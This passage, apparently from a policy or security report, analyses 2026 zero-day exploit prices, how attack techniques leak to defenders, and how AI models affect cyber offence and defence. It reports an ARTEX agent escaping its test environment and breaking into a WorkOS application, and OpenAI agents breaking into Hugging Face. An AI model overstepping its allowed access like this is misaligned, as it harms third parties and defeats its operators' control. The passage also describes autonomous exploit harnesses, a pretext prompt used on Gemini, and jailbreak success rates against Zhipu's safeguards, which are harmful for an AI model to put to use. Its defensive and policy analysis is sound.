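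Substitutes for exploits have the opposite effect. Ellis points out that buyers want access and will take a stolen password if it gets them in. Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show that it charged about $55,000 to break into Vietnam's economy ministry. A spy agency with that option will pay millions for an exploit only where cheaper methods fail.

### Cheap flaws and criminal adverts

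The phone offers also cover only a small part of what attackers use. Brokers offer much less for exploits in security and networking equipment, where Google found almost a quarter of 2025's zero-days. Crowdfense offered at most $100,000 for a way into a Cisco or Fortinet device, according to TrendAI. TrendAI's analysts also recovered an archived price list from Nvwa, a Chinese buying programme that was active in 2020 and has since disappeared. Nvwa also offered far less for exploits in such devices than for those in computers and phones. The analysts conclude that these exploits are cheap for the access they give, which makes them attractive to states that want to attack many victims and don't mind losing the exploit.

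A low price for an exploit may mean only that flaws of that kind are plentiful, not that each one is discovered quickly. Intruders on the affected devices are hard to spot, so price is a poor guide to how long the most damaging flaws stay secret.

The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied the cheaper end of the market by collecting adverts for zero-day exploits on criminal sites from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reports that Microsoft products accounted for 32 percent of the adverts and WordPress, the website software, for 15 percent. Some deals closed in under six hours. In a quarter of the adverts, the seller claimed the exploit worked on current versions, but the analysts offered no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims.

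A useful figure for exposure comes from CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), which reports that 77 percent of the flaws on sale never received a public description. This is weaker evidence that secrecy still works than it seems, because the adverts had not been up for long. If sellers posted them evenly over the ten months and BI.ZONE checked in early November, the average advert was about five months old. For 23 percent to have become public by then, the hazard (the rate at which flaws that are still secret become public) would have to be about 0.65 a year. The equivalent for newly found flaws in RAND's records is about 0.24, based on the 21 percent that became public in their first year.

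On this rough estimate, flaws sold to criminals became public nearly three times as fast as a skilled private team's flaws did before AI. The difference may have nothing to do with AI, because sellers on open forums have many customers and criminals who attack widely get noticed. Fraudulent adverts make disclosure look slower than it is, because a flaw that doesn't exist never becomes public.

### A $25 search and a $500,000 offer

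In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, found a way to take over a WordPress site without logging in. The attack combined two flaws in the core program. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the search took about ten hours with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (Kues, 2026) compares that price with his $25 computing bill. RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running one's own code on somebody else's machine. The $500,000 matches Crowdfense's offer in early 2026, which was five times what Zerodium had offered for the same class of exploit in 2019.

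*wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), by Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress sites, calls this flaw the first of its kind in the core program for nearly a decade. In the ten months of adverts that BI.ZONE studied, only one seller claimed to have a flaw in the core, while most of the WordPress offers concerned plugins, the add-ons that other developers write. The $500,000 therefore looks like a price for something that almost nobody could supply.

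The two figures measure different things. The $25 leaves out Kues's pay and any earlier searches that found nothing. Searchlight Cyber stresses that he had to know where to look, steer the model and check its results. The $500,000 is an offer he never tested, because he reported the flaws and WordPress fixed them. Even with a month of an expert's salary added, the search would have cost far less than the offer.

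Under the price formula, with RAND's hazard of 0.145, a buyer willing to pay $500,000 must value access at $122,500 a year or more. If others with the same model would find the flaw within a month on average, a buyer who values access at $122,500 a year should pay at most about $10,100. That is 98 percent less, but still about 400 times the cost of the search. Even if brokers' prices collapsed, people would still have an incentive to look for such flaws, particularly criminals who use what they find instead of selling it.

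Plugins are even easier to search. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a plugin used on more than 40,000 sites. It took him six hours. Asking prices don't yet reflect how easy such searches have become. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes a criminal seller who wanted $80,000 in May for an exploit against Joomla, a rival to WordPress. That is close to the $100,000 Zerodium offered for the same class of exploit in 2019, though nobody knows whether the seller found a buyer.

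AI has also helped build an exploit in one of the expensive classes. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that XBOW, a company that makes AI hacking tools, took six days to build a working attack on the Chrome browser that chained three flaws to run the attacker's code on Windows. This is a larger achievement than Xint's $4.24 search, which found a single Chrome flaw that the company already knew about. XBOW's chain is worth $250,000 according to the headline, and Crowdfense offered $1.5 million for a desktop Chrome chain in early 2026. If one specialist team can do this with a public model, a private buyer has to expect that others can too.

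### Which price movements would show that exclusivity is eroding

A fall in exploit prices would not by itself show that others were likely to find the same flaws, because AI could also lower prices by creating more sellers. The difference between exclusive and non-exclusive prices for the same exploit is more informative. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* records a 2024 forum listing in which the seller of a Fortinet exploit asked about $30,000 for a shared copy and $60,000 for sole ownership. More sellers would push both prices down, but the gap would close if strangers were likely to find the flaw anyway, because sole ownership would then be worth little extra.

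Suppose the exclusive price is double the non-exclusive price because other customers' use of the exploit adds to the hazard, and the flaw otherwise has RAND's hazard of 0.145. Under the formula, if AI raised that hazard twentyfold, the premium for exclusivity would shrink from 100 percent to about 8 percent. The prices here are asking prices from a single advert, but firms watching criminal forums could collect such prices in bulk.

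Comparing offers for similar products would also help show whether AI is affecting prices. In early 2026 Crowdfense offered the same $500,000 for an exploit of Apache, a web server whose code is public, as for one of Microsoft's IIS, whose code is secret. It also offered the same $100,000 for taking full control of a Linux computer as for a Windows one. Outsiders can use AI to search Apache and Linux for flaws much more easily than Microsoft's products. If Crowdfense cut its offers for Apache and Linux but not for the Microsoft products, AI would be the most likely reason, though the cut could reflect more sellers, flaws staying secret for less time, or both.

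A flaw sold for a bounty gets fixed, so the gap between what brokers and legitimate buyers pay is a rough price for secrecy. Ellis notes that Apple raised its bounty for a full chain to $2 million in 2025, which leaves Crowdfense offering 2.5 to 3.5 times as much. TrendAI calculates that brokers offer 20 to 40 times as much for a phone chain as its Pwn2Own contest pays, but that comparison overstates the premium. A seller who expects a flaw to stay secret only briefly would find the bounty more attractive. But if the gap narrows because Apple pays more, that shows only that Apple is competing harder.

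Payment terms may change before prices do. Ellis reports that the broker Maor Shwartz paid nothing in advance. Sellers received a first share after about two weeks of testing and the rest over three to six months, presumably so that the buyer could stop paying if the flaw became public. At an annual hazard of 0.145, only 7 percent of flaws would become public within six months, so a seller loses little by agreeing. At 1.18, about 45 percent would. Claudia d'Antoine expects the value of a half-day to disappear without warning, and a buyer who shares that view should insist on smaller first payments and longer instalments. Brokers don't advertise these terms, but Hacking Team's leaked emails show that it paid for its Flash exploits in three monthly instalments.

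## How attack techniques, as opposed to single flaws, reach defenders

Brokers advertise prices for exploits, but nobody advertises a price for the method that found the flaw. The method may well be worth more, because its owner can use it again after the maker fixes the first flaw. It is also easier to keep secret, because comparing a program before and after a fix shows which code was wrong but not how the finder came to look there. Outsiders can therefore find many of a private team's flaws without learning how the team searches, so RAND's survival figures for flaws are a poor guide to how long techniques stay secret.

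Techniques reach defenders in other ways. Defenders may capture an attack and analyze it, or somebody may leak the attackers' tools. Researchers take know-how to new employers or publish it, and sometimes an outsider invents the same technique. In the cases below, the delay ranges from days to sixteen years. These cases include only techniques whose secret history later became known, so the typical delay may be longer.

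### Sixteen years of silence about differential cryptanalysis

The best-documented long delay comes from codebreaking. In July 1990, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described a new attack on ciphers that resemble the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the most widely used civilian cipher. DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds under a 56-bit key. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the two outputs of each pair. An ideal cipher would produce every possible difference about equally often. If some differences appear more often, the attacker can use them to work out part of the key.

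With this attack, an ordinary PC could break a version of DES with eight rounds in a few minutes. For versions with up to 15 rounds, the attack needed fewer than 2^56 operations, the number it takes to try every key. The full cipher resisted the attack, and small changes to its design made it much weaker, which suggested that the designers had known about the attack.

In 1994, Coppersmith confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that his team at IBM had built in safeguards against differential cryptanalysis from the beginning, around 1974. With these safeguards, an attacker would need the cipher to encrypt more than 10^15 bytes of chosen messages, about a thousand terabytes. IBM had discussed the matter with the National Security Agency (NSA) and kept its design reasons secret, since publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against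 many other ciphers. Outsiders therefore learned the technique about 16 years after IBM did, and found out four years later that IBM had already known it.

The secrecy harmed designers who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis, but not people who used DES, which was already protected against it. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and researchers soon used the technique to break it.

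Independent invention can be much quicker. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir (who also co-wrote the 1990 paper) and Leonard Adleman invented the same method in 1977, and GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997. The method protects messages rather than attacking them, but the secrecy was similar. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, whereas thousands now use AI to search for flaws, so a secret way of prompting a model is unlikely to stay exclusive for 16 years.

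### The Shadow Brokers leak

A leak can suddenly reveal attack tools that have been secret for years. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published a first set of the NSA's hacking tools, which targeted network firewalls. The newest files dated from 2013, so the agency had probably kept these tools for at least three years. One tool used a flaw in Cisco firewalls that Cisco did not know about, and the company issued a warning within days.

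The Shadow Brokers published a set of the NSA's Windows hacking tools on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had fixed the main flaws a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed the fixes. On 12 May, the WannaCry worm used one of the leaked exploits to spread around the world. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used that exploit for more than five years.

Defenders learned a great deal from the files about how a leading agency ran its attacks, including the software it used to launch exploits and control the computers it had entered. But these were finished tools that did not show how the agency's researchers had chosen where to look for flaws, so even this leak revealed little about how to find the next one. Criminals got the tools on the same day as defenders and could use them without fully understanding them.

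### Publication, and a ten-year wait for a tool

Defenders can know about a technique for years before they have a good defence. The Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in November 1988, got into some computers by sending a program more data than it had set aside room for. Researchers captured the worm and worked out what it did within days. The method became common knowledge after an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* explained it step by step in November 1996. In January 1998 researchers presented StackGuard, a tool that added protection against this kind of attack to programs as developers compiled them.

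In this case, the technique was exposed within days, but a tool to defend against it took more than nine years to appear. Publication probably helped close the gap, since StackGuard appeared 14 months after the article, although attackers could read the article too.

### Researchers who change employers

People who leave a secret organisation keep their skills. Charlie Miller, who sold a Linux flaw to a US agency in 2007, had earlier spent five years at the NSA. That July he and two colleagues showed how to take over the first iPhone, less than a month after it went on sale. Outsiders cannot tell which of his methods he learned at the NSA, so they cannot measure how long those methods took to become public. The same is true of most such moves. Know-how can also reach people other than defenders, as when an L3Harris manager sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker.

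If Claudia d'Antoine is right that many of the best offensive researchers now work for AI companies, this route would be much more important. She gives no names or numbers, and she heads a company in the exploit trade that competes with AI companies for staff. But the pool is small enough for modest hiring to matter. RAND estimated in 2017 that the top tier had 300 to 3,000 people, so if AI companies had hired a hundred of them, that would be between 3 percent and a third of the total.

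Those researchers could not simply hand over what they knew, because employment contracts bind many of them and secrecy laws bind those who worked for governments. They could still use their experience to set practice tasks for a model and judge its answers, without disclosing any particular flaw. The model would then have some of their skill, though nobody could extract that skill as a written method. Any defender or attacker who got the model could use the skill without understanding it.

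If unpublished know-how had reached models this way, they would probably use attack methods that nobody had seen in public, and there is little sign of that so far. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that AI hacking tools had not produced new types of flaw or new classes of exploit. He was talking about tools that attackers had been caught using, which may be less capable than the models inside AI companies. The rise from two working Firefox exploits to 181 between two Anthropic models fits d'Antoine's claim, but general improvement in programming and reasoning could explain it equally well.

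### What an offensive firm would hide

An exploit firm that searches with AI has to hide its harness as well as the flaws it finds. The harness shows how the firm divides up the search, which tools it gives the model and how it discards false findings. A harness is ordinary software, so a single theft or leak can give outsiders a full copy that the firm can't get back.

Prompts are harder to keep private if the firm uses a commercial model, because the provider logs them. Google Threat Intelligence Group learned of several techniques this way. The group UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and presented its search for router flaws as legitimate research. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Exploit developers who worked by hand left no such record with an outside company. Some attackers now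 buy access through middlemen who hide their identity. A careful firm would keep its prompts out of a provider's logs by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

Training environments are simulated targets on which a model practises. Software scores each attempt, and training then adjusts the model to favour what worked. Good environments take a lot of expert work to build, and a captured exploit contains no trace of them. If the trained model leaked, other people could use its skills immediately but would still not know how to train the next one.

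The firm's test results may be the most useful thing to hide. They show which models find which kinds of flaw, how often and at what cost. Anthropic spent almost $20,000 on a thousand runs to learn what its model could find in OpenBSD, and a rival without those results would have to pay for a similar experiment. A firm could also test public models on the flaws it already holds and keep the ones they miss. Defenders would gain a lot from a list of the flaws these models miss, but they couldn't learn it from an ordinary attack.

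### The exploit Google caught in May 2026

Defenders learn little about an attack technique from a captured exploit, as the AI-built zero-day that criminals planned to use in 2026 shows. Long comments and an invented severity score pointed Google to AI, and the script also had the detailed help menus and textbook formatting of teaching material. Google's analysts ruled out Anthropic's Mythos and Google's own Gemini, according to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*.

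Accounts differ on whether AI also found the flaw. Google reported "high confidence" that a model helped both to discover the flaw and to write the exploit, and Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* described the case the same way. CyberScoop, which interviewed Google's chief threat analyst John Hultquist, wrote that the company had not yet determined whether AI discovered the flaw.

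The script's style doesn't show whether AI found the flaw, because someone who found it by hand could have asked a model to write the exploit, and the script would have looked the same. The kind of flaw is better evidence, since language models are good at spotting logic errors like this one, but people find them too. It is safest to treat the exploit as AI-built and leave open whether AI found the flaw.

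The maker fixed the flaw, and analysts learned from the case what careless AI-written exploits look like. They also learned that a group with a record of mass attacks had begun using AI to write exploits, though not yet very well. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors would probably have interfered with the attack. The exploit also required a valid username and password, because it bypassed only the second login check.

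Google did not say how it obtained the exploit, and it named neither the group nor the product. The criminals' prompts, their harness (if they had one) and the number of other flaws their search found also remain unknown. Nobody has published when they started, so it is unclear how long the technique was in private use. Hultquist called the case "probably the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, since an attacker can delete the telltale comments in seconds, but nobody can count the exploits that went unrecognised.

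### A harness on an open server

Attackers revealed much more later in the year by leaving a server exposed to the internet. Google's analysts found a complete system called exploit_agent on it, connected to several commercial and locally run models. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix, looked for the flaw that the fix had removed, drafted an exploit and ran it, all without a person involved.

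The server also held data stolen from victims, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A comment in a settings file labelled the project a pilot. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Google concluded that the operators spoke Russian because the comments were in Russian, but it did not name a group.

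Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on 16 November 2026. Riley (2026) points out in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the group's previous quarterly report, ten weeks earlier, had said it knew of no fully autonomous system in use against real targets. The word "pilot" suggests the system was new, so defenders may have learned of it within a few months. They could have missed an older system whose owners secured their server.

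Here defenders saw the design itself, but they learned little new from it. Companies had already been using AI to turn disclosures into exploits so they could test their customers' defences. PaperCut, which makes print management software, disclosed two flaws that attackers had used as zero-days in August. Within a day, the security company Huntress and other researchers had built working exploits with language models. Riley adds that a campaign against hundreds of organisations four days after the disclosure probably used AI-written exploits too. The server was mainly useful as evidence that attackers had joined the steps together and removed the human operator.

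### Methods that defenders published first

Defenders demonstrated much of this in public before anyone caught attackers doing it. In June 2024 Google researchers described Naptime, a harness that let a language model browse code, run scripts and use a debugger as a human researcher would. Its successor, Big Sleep, found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into a huge number of programs. The researchers gave the model a recent change to the code and asked it to look for similar mistakes that remained. Google published the flaw and the method on 1 November 2024. SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before the flawed code reached an official release.

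Google said in July 2025 that Big Sleep had also found a flaw in SQLite known only to attackers, after Google's threat analysts saw signs of a planned attack on the program. The developers fixed the flaw before the attack began. One case isn't enough to estimate a rediscovery rate, and the model searched SQLite because of the analysts' clues. But the case shows that AI search can shorten exposure to a flaw that someone is keeping secret.

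DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, arranged for the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to release their systems as open source, so anyone could study how they combined language models with fuzzing. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with systems that had to find and fix flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Theori, which came third, disclosed the Linux flaw Copy Fail in April 2026.

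Attackers can adopt a published tool quickly. ARTEX is a harness for testing a company's defences with its permission. An operator gives it a target and a goal, a planning agent splits the goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026, and *ARTEX and beyond* (Cisco Talos, 2026) reports that criminals and targeted attackers were using it within weeks. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the developer stopped publishing the code after CrowdStrike linked it to a break-in at a South Korean finance company in October. By then other users had made more than 12,000 copies.

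The gaps between publication and the first known use by attackers vary widely.

| Method | Defenders' first public use | First known use by attackers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent that finds a new flaw | November 2024 (Big Sleep) | May 2026 | 18 months, if AI found the flaw |
| AI-written exploits for the PaperCut flaws | Within a day of disclosure | Four days after disclosure | About three days |
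| ARTEX | 26 July 2026 | August 2026 | Weeks |

For AI methods that have become visible, know-how has mostly passed from defenders to attackers, the reverse of the DES case. The exposure part of the lag can therefore be zero or even negative when defenders invented the technique.

The visible cases are a biased sample, though, because investigators can study public tools and so more easily recognise attackers who use them. Markovic quotes Google's view that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them. Google also found a Chinese-linked group building its own framework, probably for espionage. A private system that worked quietly might never appear in such reports. Common methods could pass from defenders to attackers while a few well-funded teams kept better ones to themselves, much as IBM and the NSA did.

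The invention of a method also doesn't mean that defenders will use it. A researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides login systems and other services to software developers. WorkOS has since started running ARTEX against its own systems, according to Zorz. When the company announced this in early November, the tool had been public for about fifteen weeks, and attackers had been using it for most of that time.

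## How long defenders hold the strongest models first

ARTEX reached attackers within weeks because its developer had published the code, but an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can choose who uses it. Anthropic's Firefox experiments suggest that much of the skill needed to build exploits is now in the model. If so, the tooling part of the lag depends heavily on when a company lets defenders use its best model and when attackers get one as good. Both dates are easier to establish than any facts about secret flaws.

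### Who got access in 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million to cover usage costs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then.

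Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software by 22 May. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox comparison is the best public evidence that the stronger model made a difference, because the same organisation searched nearly the same program both times, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

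Anthropic itself ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its finds as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws but confirmed the severity rating for only 62.4 percent. Anthropic has published no such check of the partners' total of more than 10,000. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic says it will publish more once users have widely installed the fixes.

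On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had a place in June and that others had spent two months lobbying for one.

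OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders on 30 April, according to AppSec Santa (2026). It also runs Daybreak, the programme that jyn compared to Glasswing. By late June it had made its newer model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, stronger and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

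Microsoft had access to Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner and, from May, also had its own harness, MDASH, which it can run on Windows code that outsiders can't read. It told customers that the number of new patches would keep growing for some time. That suggests it was finding more flaws, but doesn't show how many it found with each tool.

From 21 August, Anthropic's business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They received a list of flaws with suggested fixes but could not give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from letting users steer the model directly.

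On 6 October Anthropic opened its newest models, with fewer restrictions, to vetted applicants in three tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a two-day target for decisions on the lowest tier, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Bounty hunters and volunteer maintainers can apply for this tier as individuals, with a government photo ID. Only organisations can apply for the tier that allows exploit development, and those reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of demand.

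### The suspension in June

On 12 June a US Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the same model with cyber safeguards), for every customer, according to Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare describes the government's handling of new models that summer as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

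The morning after the directive, Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) gave its subscribers GLM-5.2, and it published the weights a few days later. Nolan accepts that the two events were not strictly connected, but critics of the restrictions emphasized the timing. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who helped design American export controls, argue that restricting American models does nothing to slow the spread of these abilities without a plan for foreign open models, and that it handicaps American defenders. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, went further and treated the question of who should get Mythos as settled by events.

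That conclusion is true only if GLM-5.2 was about as good as the restricted models. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Government testers, who also measured how well it could attack, put it further behind.

### How far open models trail

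In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it or breaking a cipher. AISI classes 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty.

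The other kind of test uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into and cross without help. The main one has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI trusts this result less because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges also have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

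AISI concluded from the two tests that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It also warned that closed models had made unusually large gains in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that the tests could not predict whether open models would repeat them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind, level with Opus 4.6. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows a wide gap between it and the newest models. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the fix for each, and scores how powerful an exploit it can build. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, two models on general sale, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 38 and 41, and Mythos Preview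 scored 57. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and Mythos Preview 66, which gives some support to Schneier's doubts about how special the restricted model was.

The good results from Graphistry and Semgrep fit this, because GLM-5.2 was much closer to the leading models at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

A Lyptus Research study covered by The Decoder found that open models were 5.7 months behind on 291 offensive tasks. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

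| Tester | When | Open models tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (internal tests) | 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Several | 5.7 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

All of these estimates give the age of the closed model that an open one has just equalled. But a defender with early access wants to know how long today's best model will stay ahead, which nobody can measure until another model catches up. Mythos Preview is the only restricted model that another has arguably caught up with.

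### GLM-5.3 and the end of the first head start

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In Zhipu's own tests, the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm that they are real. Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that GLM-5.3 did worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78 percent. Given six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

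Zhipu's score on ExploitBench had more than doubled in two months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 more practice on longer and more varied tasks, and rewarded it for finding flaws, rather than training a new model from scratch. The model's skill at exploiting flaws rose further than Zhipu had intended. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open model, could not build a complete exploit for any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models managed 20 on average. GLM-5.3's gains came about a month later and made that result less reassuring.

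Zhipu held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, and gave early access to selected partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Zhipu argued that advanced defensive tools should also be available to small security teams and open-source developers, and that a few closed companies should not control them. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Zhipu said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. It offered to scan open-source projects, but acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once it released the weights.

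Fasano and colleagues got past Zhipu's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but anyone can download the weights and check the result.

GLM-5.3's gap to Mythos Preview matters more here than its gap to Mythos 5. Zhipu reported a score of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two testers used different set-ups and Zhipu's score for GLM-5.2 was three points above CAISI's. In a comparison reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 looks weaker on long attacks. When the security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage scenarios, it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for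 an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag, if counted back from GLM-5.3's release, would put the model level with closed models from early 2026, slightly before Mythos Preview.

If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview at building exploits, the head start ended around 28 August, two weeks after Zhipu's announcement. Defenders who were admitted earlier had a longer head start.

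| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model | Lead over the open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's first members | 7 April, some several weeks earlier | Almost 5 months or more |
| The 150 organisations added later | 2 June at the earliest | Less than 3 months |
| Anthropic's business customers (scans only) | 21 August | About a week |
| Individuals and testing firms | 6 October | None; more than 5 weeks behind |

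Anthropic had expected other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months of June, but an open model reached it, or came very close, in less than three.

### A head start or a delay

The case for restricting access is stronger than it might seem from the small number of partners. When Mozilla or the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected, so a hospital can benefit from Glasswing without using the model. The argument only works for widely used software whose owner was admitted to Glasswing, so it doesn't cover the hospital's own booking system, a WordPress plugin written by one person, or a router from a company that has closed.

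Partners could also find it harder to share what they learned than the argument assumes. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, as Quartz (2026) reported. He urged OpenAI and Anthropic's other competitors to adopt the same approach. If a partner can fix its own code but can't describe a new kind of flaw to others, the lag shortens for its customers but for hardly anyone else.

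Joshua Saxe and Zhipu both argue from the viewpoint of defenders without access. But restrictions keep out attackers too, so an unapproved defender is worse off than an attacker only if the attacker can get equally good help elsewhere. From mid-June attackers had GLM-5.2. Defenders could buy access to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which CAISI scored nearly twice as high at building exploits, so on model ability alone defenders were still ahead.

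Refusals changed that, because CAISI had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and ordinary customers can't. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. A defender often needs to build an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a closed model may refuse to help. In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that the guardrails on American models hindered the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, instead. This is a strong example for Saxe's side.

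Vetting can be quick, though. AppSec Santa describes being blocked by Claude one morning and approved for security work that afternoon, although that was for a model weaker than Mythos. Mythos-class models became available to individual researchers only in October, so defenders outside Glasswing had most reason to complain from June, when GLM-5.2 came out, until then.

Cost is a smaller barrier than it was. A full run at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made the least progress. Both small teams and criminals benefit from these prices.

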